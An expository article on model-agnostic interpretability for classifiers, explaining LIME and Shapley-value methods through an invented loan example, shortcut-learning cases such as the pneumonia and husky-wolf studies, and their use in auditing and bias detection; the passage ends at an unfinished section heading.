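# Model-agnostic interpretability for machine learning classifiers, and its use in control and bias detection

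## Classifiers, access to their internals, and what control and bias mean

A classifier is a trained model that assigns an input to a category. For example, it might label an email as spam, identify pneumonia in an X-ray, or predict that a loan applicant will repay. Banks, hospitals, employers and courts use classifiers to make or support decisions about people, but often nobody can explain in plain terms why an input got the answer it did. One response is model-agnostic interpretability, a set of methods that explain a classifier solely by choosing inputs and observing the outputs, so they work on any classifier regardless of its internal design. People want such explanations mainly to keep automated decisions under human control and to find out whether those decisions are biased.

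### How a classifier decides

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan give the standard picture in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness in machine learning. A classifier is a function that takes the known features of a case, such as an income, a word or a patch of an image, and returns a guess about something unknown. Most classifiers compute a score from the features, often a probability, and then compare it with a threshold. A learning algorithm fits the scoring rule to training examples, which are past cases with known outcomes, or labels. Accuracy, the share of cases where the guess matches the outcome, can mislead. A classifier that always predicts "no fatal traffic accident next year" is right about nearly everyone but useless for judging risk.

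A small invented loan classifier makes this concrete. It has three yes-or-no features, each worth 1 or 0: steady income (x1), low debt (x2) and living in district A (x3). Its score is

0.2 + 0.3·x1 + 0.1·x2 + 0.2·x1·x3

and the bank approves the loan at 0.65 or more. The last term multiplies two features, so living in district A adds 0.2 for an applicant with a steady income and nothing for an applicant without one. District is also a proxy for ethnicity. The ethnic make-up of district A differs from that of the rest of the city, so an address carries information about ethnicity, although the classifier never receives ethnicity as an input. Only eight kinds of applicant are possible:

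| Applicant | Outside district A | Inside district A |
|---|---|---|
| No steady income, high debt | 0.2, refused | 0.2, refused |
| No steady income, low debt | 0.3, refused | 0.3, refused |
| Steady income, high debt | 0.5, refused | 0.7, approved |
| Steady income, low debt | 0.6, refused | 0.8, approved |

An applicant from outside district A with a steady income and low debt scores 0.6, and the bank refuses the loan. The same applicant inside the district scores 0.8 and gets it. Low debt raises a score by 0.1 but never changes a decision. In effect, the bank lends to people in district A with a steady income and to no one else. This is not obvious from the formula.

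### Two kinds of black box

The loan formula is simple enough to follow once seen. Real classifiers can be hard to understand for two different reasons, and the term "black box" covers both. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, separates functions too complicated for any human to comprehend from functions that are proprietary. Her main example of a proprietary function is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use in parole and bail decisions to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Sokol and Flach point out in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) that a proprietary system may be transparent to its creators. The loan classifier would be a proprietary black box if the bank kept the formula secret, and the bank could fix this by publishing one line. Burrell, in *How the Machine Thinks*, adds technical illiteracy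 as a separate source of opacity. Like complexity, it would remain after publication, because a refused applicant may be unable to read the formula.

Complexity is harder to deal with because it comes from the way developers make these models. In *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019), Zednik observes that developers choose the architecture, such as a decision tree or a neural network, but have limited influence on how the trained system solves its problem. Training adjusts the model's numbers until the outputs fit the examples, whether or not a person can interpret them, so a model can become very accurate without becoming easier to follow. According to Molnar's textbook chapter *Methods Overview*, one prediction by a neural network can take millions of multiplications. Each multiplication is simple, but their number and the way they interact make the prediction hard to follow.

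What outsiders can find out about a model depends on their access to it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) defines black-box access as the ability to submit inputs and analyse the outputs. White-box access is full access to the model, including its weights (the numbers learned in training), its internal activity on a given input, and its gradients, which measure how the output shifts when an input or a weight changes slightly. Grey-box access falls between the two. The paper also distinguishes "outside-the-box" access, which covers the model's training data, documentation and internal test results.

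Black-box access to the loan classifier reveals nearly as much as access to the model itself. Eight queries cover every possible applicant, and if the bank returns scores, anyone can work out the formula from them. If the bank returns only yes or no, the same queries reveal the rule about income and district but not that debt is part of the score. A classifier with thirty yes-or-no features, however, has more than a billion possible applicants, which is too many to test. Casper and colleagues stress that auditors must then use rules of thumb to choose which inputs to try.

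### What a test score leaves open

Opacity matters partly because high accuracy does not show that a classifier relies on the right things. Developers usually split one dataset at random into training and test sets, so any accidental pattern in the data appears in both. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates the problem with a network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but did no better than guessing once the positions varied. It had learned to use location, whereas a person would have used shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked, since the moons were smaller. Location, shape and pixel count all give the same accuracy as long as the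 test pictures resemble the training pictures.

Geirhos and colleagues call such a rule a shortcut. It exploits a spurious correlation, a pattern in the training data that predicts the label there but not in real use. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines this formally by splitting the input into a core part and a spurious part. The spurious part adds information about the label y in the training data, where P(y | core, spurious) differs from P(y | core), but not in deployment, where the two are equal. A feature is therefore spurious only relative to a particular place and time of use.

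In the best-known medical case, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest X-rays from two hospital systems and tested them on a third. The network trained on both systems together had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those systems and 0.815 at the third. AUC is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The network had probably learned to use the source hospital as a shortcut. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of X-rays at one training hospital and 1.2% at the other, so ranking images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A network could also identify the source hospital from the image in more than 99.9% of cases. When Zech and colleagues resampled the data so that both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, performance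 at the third hospital matched performance on data from the training hospitals. They could not fully assess what else contributed, but this experiment is strong evidence for the hospital shortcut.

Later experiments built in the shortcut deliberately to see how much damage it could do. *Stable but Wrong* (2026) selected X-rays so that every enlarged heart in the training data came with one projection view and every normal heart with the other. The resulting classifier scored 97.9% in validation, 98.2% on test images that kept the pairing, and 39.6% on test images that broke it. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, did something similar with collapsed lungs and the chest drains doctors insert to treat them. Their standard network had an AUC of 0.995 where drains went with the disease and 0.226, far worse than guessing, where the pairing was reversed.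 Large pretrained image models did better but still had the problem. These figures are little evidence of how often shortcuts occur, since the researchers created them, but they show that a classifier can score very well in validation while relying almost entirely on a shortcut.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, the number that starts off the random steps in training. The models had equivalent test scores but behaved differently on tests the team had designed to probe particular weaknesses. One kind of probe is the paired-input test, which compares the outputs on two inputs that differ in only one respect. The loan applicant who scores 0.6 outside district A and 0.8 inside it is such a pair.

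### Kinds of explanation

A readable model, such as a short list of rules or the loan formula, is simple enough for a person to follow directly and needs no separate explanation. For other models, people use post-hoc explanations, which a separate procedure produces after training. Molnar's chapter divides post-hoc methods by the access they need. A model-specific method uses the internals of one kind of model, for instance by finding which images a given neuron responds to most. A model-agnostic method needs only black-box access. It alters some data, collects the model's outputs on the altered data and summarises the results. LIME, for example, fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around one input.

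A local explanation accounts for one decision, such as the refusal of one loan, and a global explanation accounts for the classifier as a whole. Many methods, local and global, are feature attributions, which give each feature a number for its share in an output. In the loan formula, however, the final 0.2 belongs to income and district jointly, so any attribution has to split it somehow. A counterfactual explanation instead names a small change to the input that would have changed the decision. For the refused applicant with steady income and low debt, that change would be an address in district A.

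Fidelity is how well an explanation matches what the model does, and Rudin warns that matching the outputs is not enough. Suppose everyone in district A belonged to one ethnic group and everyone outside it to another. The explanation "The bank lends to steady earners from the first group" would reproduce every decision correctly, even though the bank's formula doesn't include ethnicity. Rudin makes this point about models that predict rearrest from age and criminal history. Both features correlate with race in her data, so an explanation based on race could match the predictions closely and still misdescribe the computation.

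### Who needs control, and for what

Control over a classifier means people's ability to predict what it will do, correct it, contest its decisions or withdraw it. Different people need different parts of this control.

A developer mostly needs to correct the model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, argue that designers who understand why a model makes its predictions can better change its features, tune it or replace it. The developer of the loan classifier, for example, needs to find the term that combines income and district. A buyer needs to predict how a model will behave on cases its developer never saw, and often has to choose between it and an existing system. The third hospital in the pneumonia study was in roughly the buyer's position, and the developer's own test score would have misled it.

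An official who oversees classifiers has to judge thousands of decisions at once. According to Cen and Alur's *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the purposes of an audit include checking whether a system complies with the law and whether the developer's claims about it are true. New York City, for example, requires an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools before their first use and every year after. A person who contests a decision cares about one case. Casper and colleagues note that in some jurisdictions, including the European Union, people harmed by an automated decision may have a right to an explanation, and what they learn from it may entitle them to a remedy.

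An explanation that serves one of these people can be useless to another. "You would have got the loan in district A" gives the applicant grounds for complaint but doesn't give the official any approval rates. People also differ in how much detail they can handle. Ribeiro and colleagues cite one case in which 41 rules were overwhelming and another in which a user patiently worked through 29,050.

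### Three meanings of bias

One meaning of bias is that a classifier uses a protected attribute or a proxy for it. A protected attribute is a characteristic on which the law restricts different treatment. In the United States these include race, sex, religion and disability. Deleting the attribute from the data is often a poor remedy, because a classifier can infer it from the remaining features. *Classification* explains that many features that each correlate slightly with sex, such as visits to particular websites, can together predict it well. Postcodes can similarly predict race, an example in the Stanford course text *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*. The loan classifier is biased in this sense, since changing only the district turns a refusal into an approval.

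Bias can also mean unequal results between groups, either in outcomes, such as approval rates, or in errors, such as the share of people refused among those who would have repaid. Outside district A, the loan classifier approves no one, so it refuses 100% of those who would have repaid. But results can be unequal even if the classifier doesn't use district. If the bank approved everyone with a steady income, and 60% of people inside the district had one compared with 40% outside, the approval rates would be 60% and 40%. Income would then also carry some information about ethnicity, so the difference between a proxy and an ordinary feature is one of degree. Unequal error rates do not by themselves prove that a model is badly made, because when groups differ in how often the outcome occurs, even the most accurate possible predictor will generally make errors at different rates.

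The last meaning of bias is reliance on a spurious correlation, which need not involve a protected group, as with the chest drains. Suppose borrowers in district A repaid reliably in the training years because a large local employer deducted repayments from wages, and that employer has since closed. District would predict repayment in the old data but not today, and better data would fix the problem. If borrowers in the district still repay more often, the correlation is not spurious, but the classifier is still using district as a proxy for ethnicity, which better data would not change.

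These problems also require different evidence to detect. A paired-input test can show that the classifier uses district. Detecting group differences requires records of each person's group, plus repayment outcomes if the concern is errors. A spurious correlation may go unnoticed until someone collects data from the place where the classifier is used.

### Four positions on what to do

Ribeiro and colleagues propose explaining an uninterpretable classifier from the outside, which leaves developers free to use whatever model works best. Rudin argues against using such classifiers for high-stakes decisions and recommends building an interpretable model that serves as its own explanation. Cen and Alur give priority to testing behaviour. They argue that auditors should at a minimum be able to query a system, because the results can be attributed to that system with certainty. Casper and colleagues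 argue that queries alone are too weak for a rigorous audit, and that auditors also need access to the model's internals and to records of how its developers made it.

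## The case for explaining a classifier from the outside

Ribeiro and colleagues argue for explaining classifiers from the outside because, for many tasks, nobody can make a model that is both accurate and simple enough to read. One of their examples is judging whether a sentence expresses a positive or a negative opinion. The vocabulary alone is too large for a short list of rules, and words change one another's meaning, as "not" does in "not bad". Images and sound raise the same problem. A readable model for such a task has to be small, so it will make more mistakes. If a separate procedure provides the explanation, the model no longer has to be small.

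### What separation allows

Readable models also limit the kind of explanation people can get. A rule list can only offer rules, and its developer has to choose the level of detail before training, for instance by capping the number of rules. With a separate explanation procedure, both the kind of explanation and the level of detail can be chosen after training. Without changing the classifier, a bank could show a refused applicant the two features that mattered most, show its own analysts twenty, and tell applicants who ask what would have to change for them to get the loan. If the bank can also measure how closely each explanation matches the classifier, it can pick the closest one or withhold a poor one.

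An explanation doesn't have to use the model's own features. Many text classifiers work on embeddings, long lists of numbers that stand for words or sentences and mean nothing to a reader, so even a very short formula over them would be unreadable. An outside method can delete words from the sentence, record how the output changes, and explain the result in terms of those words.

Explaining a classifier from the outside also makes it easier to switch models. Suppose the bank replaces its loan formula with a neural network. Staff who had learned to work from the formula would have to start again, but staff who had always used a chart of feature weights could keep using the same chart. A common format also makes it easier to choose between models, since even two readable models, such as a rule list and a decision tree, are hard to compare side by side. Ribeiro and colleagues use the same kind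 of bar chart to explain how two very different classifiers, a weighted sum over single words and a neural network that works on embeddings, judge the sentence "This is not bad." For the neural network, "not" and "bad" both get positive weights, although only the two together make the sentence positive, because a chart of single-word weights has no other way to show a combination. The same difficulty arises with income and district in the loan formula.

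*Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) compares LightGBM, which combines many decision trees, with large language models that classify borrowers from a written prompt. The two kinds of model have little in common, but both return a probability, so the same attribution method, SHAP, works on both. SHAP needs about 440 model calls for each borrower.

This argument depends mostly on the claim about accuracy, but Ribeiro and colleagues don't say that readable models are always less accurate. They accept that a readable model may be preferable when a few carefully built features make it as accurate as a black box. A common format would still be useful then, but it is a much weaker reason than accuracy to choose a model nobody can understand.

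### When outsiders can only send queries

People outside a company often have to explain its classifier from the outside because they can't access the weights or gradients that other methods need. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), external researchers often rely on black-box access, and competition is making companies more secretive about their data and model designs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that developers decide what access to give to the most advanced AI systems, and often allow only queries.

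In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) audited five commercial services that detect hate speech. The team had no access to weights, gradients or training data, so they sent over five million queries and used SHAP to estimate how much each piece of a text contributed to its score. They found that the services frequently relied on group identity terms, such as "black", to predict hate speech. They could not have used a method that reads the models' internals without the companies' cooperation. But the SHAP analyses of two of the services took two weeks of continuous requests.

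*RoPE-LIME* (Picov and Goru, 2026) saves many calls to a closed language model by taking one fixed output from it and using a smaller open model to work out which parts of the input mattered for that output. However, the attributions then come from the smaller model's probabilities, and the two models may not agree.

How much an auditor gains from access to a classifier's internals depends on the task. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks as auditors and varied what they could see. When the task was to estimate the gap between two groups in a classifier's average prediction, access to internals cut the error by only 0.01 to 0.03. More queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the auditing network was large enough to use them. This makes sense because the gap depends only on the classifier's outputs. Another task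 was to catch a developer who answers a query with the model's response to a different input. An auditor that saw only the yes-or-no predictions did no better than guessing, and access to internals helped. This also matters for explanations from the outside, because they assume that the answers come from the classifier in use.

### Difficulties the position paper concedes

Ribeiro and colleagues accept that a very complex model may be impossible to understand globally. Local explanations can also contradict each other, because a flexible model may use a feature differently depending on the values of other features. For example, someone who saw only the explanation for a loan applicant without a steady income would conclude that district doesn't matter.

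They also concede that law or ethics may demand an exact explanation in some fields, and that a black box may then be unacceptable or even illegal. An outside explanation can't meet that demand, however good it is, because it is an approximation. It is also harder to act on what an outside explanation reveals. They could point only to a basic remedy, deleting bad features and retraining, whereas a developer can more easily build a user's correction into a readable model.

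### How LIME works

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. By January 2025, 21,343 papers had cited it, according to *Which LIME should I trust?*, a survey by Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025). *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) attributes LIME's lasting popularity, despite documented instability across repeated runs, to its speed and its ability to work on any model.

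LIME assumes that a classifier too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply near one input. Call the classifier's score f and the input x. LIME looks for a simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where L measures how badly g matches f near x, π sets what counts as near, and Ω measures how complicated g is. In practice this takes five steps.

1. **Describe the input in parts that people recognise.** For a text, the parts are its words. For an image, they are superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. Each part gets a 1 if it is present and a 0 if it is not, so the original input is a row of ones.

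2. **Make altered copies and query the classifier on each.** Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)*, illustrate this with a photograph of a tree frog, turning random patches grey and recording the probability of "tree frog" each time. Molnar's textbook chapter *LIME* uses a YouTube comment, "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)", which a classifier considers spam with probability 0.99. In his examples, copies that keep "channel!" still score 0.99 and copies without it score 0.17, whatever else is missing.

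3. **Weight the copies by closeness.** A copy z gets the weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ is a width that the user chooses. An unchanged copy has weight 1, and the weight falls as the copy differs more. A small σ makes it fall quickly.

4. **Fit a linear model.** LIME gives each part a weight so as to minimise the sum, over all copies, of π(z)·(f(z) − g(z′))², where z′ is the row of ones and zeros that describes z. A mistake on a close copy therefore counts for more than a mistake on a distant one.

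5. **Keep at most K parts.** Here Ω is infinite for any model with more than K non-zero weights, which rules such models out. Finding the best K parts exactly would take too long, so LIME chooses them with the lasso, a type of regression that pushes most weights to zero, and then refits the weights of those K by least squares.

In the paper, explaining a forest of 1,000 decision trees with 5,000 copies took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction by Inception, Google's image network, took about ten minutes.

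The choice of input parts limits what LIME can explain. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that calls sepia-toned photographs "retro". The tone covers the whole photograph, so a list of patches can't explain the prediction. LIME's linear model may also fit the classifier badly, even close to the input. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest estimating this error on the altered copies of the input that LIME generates, and showing the estimate to the user.

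For tabular data, queries alone aren't quite enough. The *lime package*, the software version of the method, draws new values from the distribution of each feature in the training data, according to its documentation. So an outsider would need the bank's data, or a reasonable substitute, to explain its decisions this way.

### The refused applicant

The applicant from outside district A has a steady income and low debt, but scores 0.6 and needs 0.65. Because only eight inputs are possible, LIME does not need random copies and can fit its linear model directly to the scores in the table.

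If all eight inputs count equally, the best fit is

0.15 + 0.4·x1 + 0.1·x2 + 0.1·x3

The fit gives district a weight of 0.1, which averages its actual effects of 0.2 for applicants with a steady income and 0 for the rest. The fit also gives this applicant a score of 0.65, which would have been enough for the loan.

Now suppose that only four inputs count: the applicant and the three neighbours who differ from the applicant in one feature. Losing the steady income lowers the score to 0.3, high debt lowers it to 0.5, and a move to district A raises it to 0.8. The fit is then

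0.2 + 0.3·x1 + 0.1·x2 + 0.2·x3

This fit matches all four scores exactly and gives district a weight of 0.2, double the earlier figure. It is less accurate further away. For an applicant inside the district with no steady income and high debt, it predicts a score of 0.4, while the bank's score is 0.2.

LIME's answer lies between these two, depending on its kernel width σ. If D² is the number of features that differ from the applicant's, the weight on district is 0.2/(1 + exp(−1/σ²)). The fraction 1/(1 + exp(−1/σ²)) is the weighted share of inputs with a steady income, the only inputs for which district makes a difference.

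| Width σ | Income | Low debt | District A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 1.3 | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Very large | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The limit K can make the difference more serious. With equal weights, debt and district tie for second place, so a list of two features might omit district. A list of one feature would name only income, which the applicant already has. The difference also depends on the kind of output. If the bank returns only yes or no, the four-input fit gives district a weight of 1 and the other features 0, while equal weights split the credit evenly between income and district.

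All of these fits are calculated correctly. The equal-weight fit describes the average effect of district across all possible applicants, and the four-input fit describes its effect for someone like this applicant, which is presumably what the applicant wants to know. The formula makes the choice easy here, but users of LIME don't have the formula. Molnar reports that the Python version sets the width at 0.75 times the square root of the number of features, which comes to 1.3 for the loan classifier. He knows of no good way to find the right width, and shows a case where changing it turns a positive effect into a negative one.

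Tests on other data show the same problem as the loan example. In *s-LIME*, Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) explained a wine classifier's prediction and found that raising the width from 0.75 to 100 changed the order of the features. Narrowing it to 0.1 didn't help, because nearly all the weight fell on the original input, leaving almost nothing to fit, and every feature got a coefficient of zero. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) shows mathematically that the width also affects the size of LIME's coefficients, and advises against reading much into their exact values.

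### Choosing which cases to show

A developer who wants to judge the whole classifier can't read thousands of local explanations. The LIME paper therefore adds submodular pick, which selects a small number B of cases whose explanations together cover the most important features. It puts the explanations in a grid W with a row for each case and a column for each feature, and scores the importance of feature j as the square root of the sum of the absolute values in its column. The value of a set of cases is the total importance of the features that appear in at least one of their explanations. Each feature counts only once, so adding a case whose explanation uses the same features as another's doesn't increase the total.

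Finding the best set is computationally hard, so the procedure repeatedly adds whichever case contributes most. This guarantees at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value. With narrow-width explanations and room for one case, it would choose a loan applicant with a steady income over one without, because the first applicant's explanation includes all three features and the second's omits district. The procedure helps with inconsistent explanations, but it only selects among local explanations and can't reveal a pattern that none of them contains.

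### The experiments in the LIME paper

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested whether LIME finds the features a classifier uses. They trained two kinds of readable model, sparse logistic regression and decision trees, on reviews of books and DVDs, and limited the models to at most ten words per review so that the right answers were known. LIME's ten-word explanations recovered over 90% of these words on average, for both kinds of model and both sets of reviews. A simpler method, which removes one word at a time until the prediction changes, did much worse on decision trees, where deleting a single word often has no effect. The result is good evidence for models this simple, but weaker evidence for large neural networks, for which nobody has a list of right answers. The test also did not check whether LIME gave the words the correct weights.

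In one of the next experiments, which used simulated people, the researchers added ten artificial features that were linked to the label in the training and validation data but not in the test data. They then looked for pairs of classifiers whose validation accuracy was within 0.1 percentage points but whose test accuracy differed by at least 5 points. A simulated user had to pick the better classifier in each pair, and distrusted every artificial feature that appeared in the explanations, though real people may not recognise a bad feature. LIME combined with submodular pick gave the best results, especially when the user saw only a few cases.

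For a test with real people, the researchers trained a classifier on a well-known collection of newsgroup messages to separate posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The classifier relied heavily on coincidental patterns in the data. The word "Posting", part of the message header, appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The researchers trained a second classifier on a cleaned version of the messages. They collected 819 web pages on each subject to see how well both classifiers would do in real use.

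| Classifier | Newsgroup test data | New web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

The classifier with the higher test score was the wrong choice, and did not do much better than guessing in the real world. The researchers showed crowd workers with no expertise in machine learning explanations of six documents from both classifiers and asked which would do better in the real world. They did this with 100 people for each combination of explanation method and way of choosing documents. Workers were good at picking the cleaned classifier in every condition, and best with LIME and submodular pick. But every condition included explanations, so the experiment doesn't measure how well people would have done with the documents and predictions alone. Ribeiro and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people looked at many of a classifier's mistakes on this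 collection and still missed its serious problems.

Crowd workers also tried to repair the original classifier. Ten people each read ten explanations and marked words that the classifier should ignore, and the researchers retrained it separately for each person without those words. Five new people then worked on each of the ten resulting classifiers, and another five on each of those, which made 250 classifiers by the end. Accuracy on the new web pages rose, although the workers had never seen those pages. A round took 3.6 minutes on average, so three rounds took under eleven minutes. With submodular pick, workers had removed an average of 200 words by the end, against 157 with randomly chosen cases. This is the paper's most direct evidence of control in the sense of correction, because people without technical training found a spurious correlation and improved the classifier by removing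 it.

In the best-known experiment, researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell huskies from wolves, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. It learned to predict "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the image. The researchers showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had all taken a machine learning course. They then showed the students the same photographs with LIME's explanations, which highlighted the patches that counted towards the prediction.

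| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but the same students answered the same questions twice, and no comparison group saw the photographs again without the explanations. Some of the improvement could have come from the extra time, and only later user studies with proper controls could rule that out. Snow is also an easy shortcut to spot in the highlighted patches. The pneumonia network that could identify which hospital an X-ray came from may have used something much harder to see, and a doctor shown the highlighted patches might not have known what they meant.

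## Explaining one decision with Shapley values, rules and counterfactuals

LIME gives the refused applicant's district a weight between 0.10 and 0.20, depending on the kernel width the user chooses. Shapley values avoid that particular choice. They are the only division of credit that meets a few conditions a fair division should meet. Neither counterfactual explanations nor anchors (rules that settle a decision) divide credit.

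### A game among features

We can underestimate a feature's contribution if we measure it by hiding only that feature and seeing how much the output changes. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) illustrates this with the expression "1 OR 1", which is true. If we hide either 1, the expression is still certain to be true, so each 1 seems to contribute nothing. Their contribution shows up only when both are hidden.

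The remedy comes from cooperative game theory. A game has n players and a function v that gives the worth of every coalition, meaning every subset of the players. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide the worth of the whole group. The players join one at a time, and each receives the amount by which the worth rises when they join. That amount depends on who has already joined, so the Shapley value averages it over every possible order. For player i,

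φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every coalition S that leaves out i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S join before i. Those members can arrive in |S|! different orders, the players after i in (n − |S| − 1)! orders, and there are n! orders altogether.

To explain a decision, the features become the players, and v(S) is the average score when the features in S keep the applicant's values and the others vary. Suppose each of the loan classifier's three inputs is 1 half the time, independently of the others. For the refused applicant, who has a steady income and low debt but lives outside district A, the averages are:

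| Features held at the applicant's values | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.45 |
| Income | 0.65 |
| Low debt | 0.50 |
| District | 0.40 |
| Income and low debt | 0.70 |
| Income and district | 0.55 |
| Low debt and district | 0.45 |
| All three | 0.60 |

Low debt adds 0.05 whenever it joins. District lowers the average by 0.10 if income has already joined and by 0.05 if it hasn't. Income comes before district in half of the six orders, so district gets −0.075. Income adds 0.20 if it joins before district and 0.15 if it joins after, so it gets +0.175. The three attributions sum to 0.15, the gap between this applicant's score of 0.60 and the average of 0.45.

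Shapley proved that this is the only division that satisfies four conditions. The shares must add up to the whole amount (efficiency). Two players who add the same amount to every coalition must get the same share (symmetry), and a player who never adds anything must get nothing (dummy). If one game is the sum of two others, each player's share must be the sum of their shares in those two (additivity).

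Only one answer satisfies these conditions because any game can be split into parts that each belong to one group of players. Within each part, the group's members share equally and everyone else gets nothing. Additivity then means that each player's total is the sum of their shares. In the loan example, income alone adds 0.20 and district alone subtracts 0.05, but together they add 0.10 rather than 0.15. The difference of −0.05 belongs to the pair, so each gets −0.025. This equal split is a convention about fairness and doesn't follow from the bank's formula.

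### Hiding a feature from a classifier that needs every value

A classifier usually can't score an applicant with no district. In earlier work, Štrumbelj and Kononenko handled this by retraining the classifier on every subset of features, which requires the training data and the learning algorithm. Their 2010 method only needs to query the trained classifier. To estimate a feature's contribution, it picks a random order of the features and a random second case, then builds two inputs. Both inputs take the applicant's values for features that come before the chosen feature in the order, and the second case's values for features that come after it. The chosen feature has the applicant's value in one input and the second case's value in the other. The estimate is the average difference between the two inputs' scores over many random draws.

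Štrumbelj and Kononenko calculate that, even in the worst case, about 65,000 samples per feature are enough to bring 99% of estimates within 0.01 of the true value, regardless of the number of features. In their tests, about a thousand gave a reasonably low error. Explaining a model with 279 features could still take more than an hour on a laptop of the time.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, short for Shapley Additive Explanations. They observed that LIME and five other methods all produce an explanation of the same form, a base value plus one number for each feature. They proved that only Shapley values give such an explanation three properties:

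- **Local accuracy.** The base value and the attributions add up to the model's output. LIME can break this. Its equal-weight fit gave the refused applicant 0.65 instead of 0.60.
- **Missingness.** A feature that is absent from the input gets zero.
- **Consistency.** If a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much to every coalition as before, its attribution doesn't fall.

They also asked crowd workers to divide credit in two tiny models. In one, three men earn $5 because the best of them answered five questions correctly, while the second answered four and the third none. The Shapley split is $3, $2 and nothing. People's answers agreed much more closely with SHAP than with the rival methods. But only 30 people judged one model and 52 the other, and the study tested how people prefer to divide credit in models they fully understand, so it is weak evidence that SHAP values help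 anyone understand a large model.

Lundberg and Lee handle a hidden feature by averaging over the values it could take given the known features. In practice, model-agnostic SHAP usually treats features as independent and replaces the hidden ones with values from a background dataset, which can produce combinations of values that no real person could have. Versions that account for dependence between features have other problems. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a mathematical taxonomy from 2026, points out that the uniqueness theorem takes the function v as given, so it does not determine which v to use.

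The choice of background data can change an attribution substantially. If only 20% of the background applicants live in district A, instead of half, the refused applicant's attribution for district shrinks from −0.075 to −0.03. If the bank uses only applicants from outside the district as its background, the attribution is zero, even though district is the reason this person didn't get the loan. All three figures are correct Shapley values, but each is based on a comparison with a different group of people, so an attribution means little without a description of the background data.

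### KernelSHAP and the cost of exact values

The formula needs the worth of all 2ⁿ coalitions. With 20 features and 100 background cases, that is more than 100 million model calls for one decision. KernelSHAP, the model-agnostic estimator that Lundberg and Lee proposed, turns the sum into a regression like LIME's. It fits a linear model g to the worth of the coalitions by minimising

Σ π(S) · (v(S) − g(S))², with π(S) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) · |S| · (n − |S|) ]

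where C(n, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty coalition and the full one, which forces g to match both exactly. With every coalition included, the coefficients of g are the Shapley values. With a sample of coalitions, they are estimates.

In the loan example the remaining six coalitions all have the same weight, and the best fit has coefficients +0.175, +0.05 and −0.075, as before. This fit is off by 0.025 on four of the six, because a linear model can't represent the joint effect of income and district. With ten features, a coalition of one or nine features gets 70 times the weight of a coalition of five. LIME's weights, by contrast, fall steadily as more of the input changes.

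Estimators have since improved. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, explain why it helps to sample every coalition together with its complement, the coalition of all the other features. Shapley values depend only on the gaps between the two. For income, the gaps are 0.15 (all three features against none), 0.20 (income against the other two), 0.30 (income and debt against district) and 0.05 (income and district against debt). Its attribution is

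⅓ × 0.15 + ⅓ × 0.20 + ⅙ × 0.30 + ⅙ × 0.05 = 0.175

Shapley values don't change when the same amount is added to the values of a coalition and its complement, so an estimator that models that shared part wastes effort. OddSHAP uses decision trees to find the combinations of features that matter, then fits only the part that affects the difference between a coalition and its complement. On eight test problems, with about 100 evaluations per feature, it had the best average rank among eleven estimators and the lowest error on all four problems with 60 or more features. On the largest problem, with 101 features, its mean squared error was 0.13, compared with 0.75 for LeverageSHAP, an improved version of KernelSHAP.

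In *ShapleyOG*, Rundel, Witter and colleagues (2026) instead use earlier results to choose each new pair of coalitions. They found the extra computation worthwhile when one evaluation takes about a tenth of a second or more.

*Verified SHAP* (2026) notes that a single run of an estimator still gives no indication of its variance, and that 100 repetitions of KernelSHAP took between two and six minutes on three datasets. Better estimators also don't help with choosing the background.

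### An attribution is not the effect of a change

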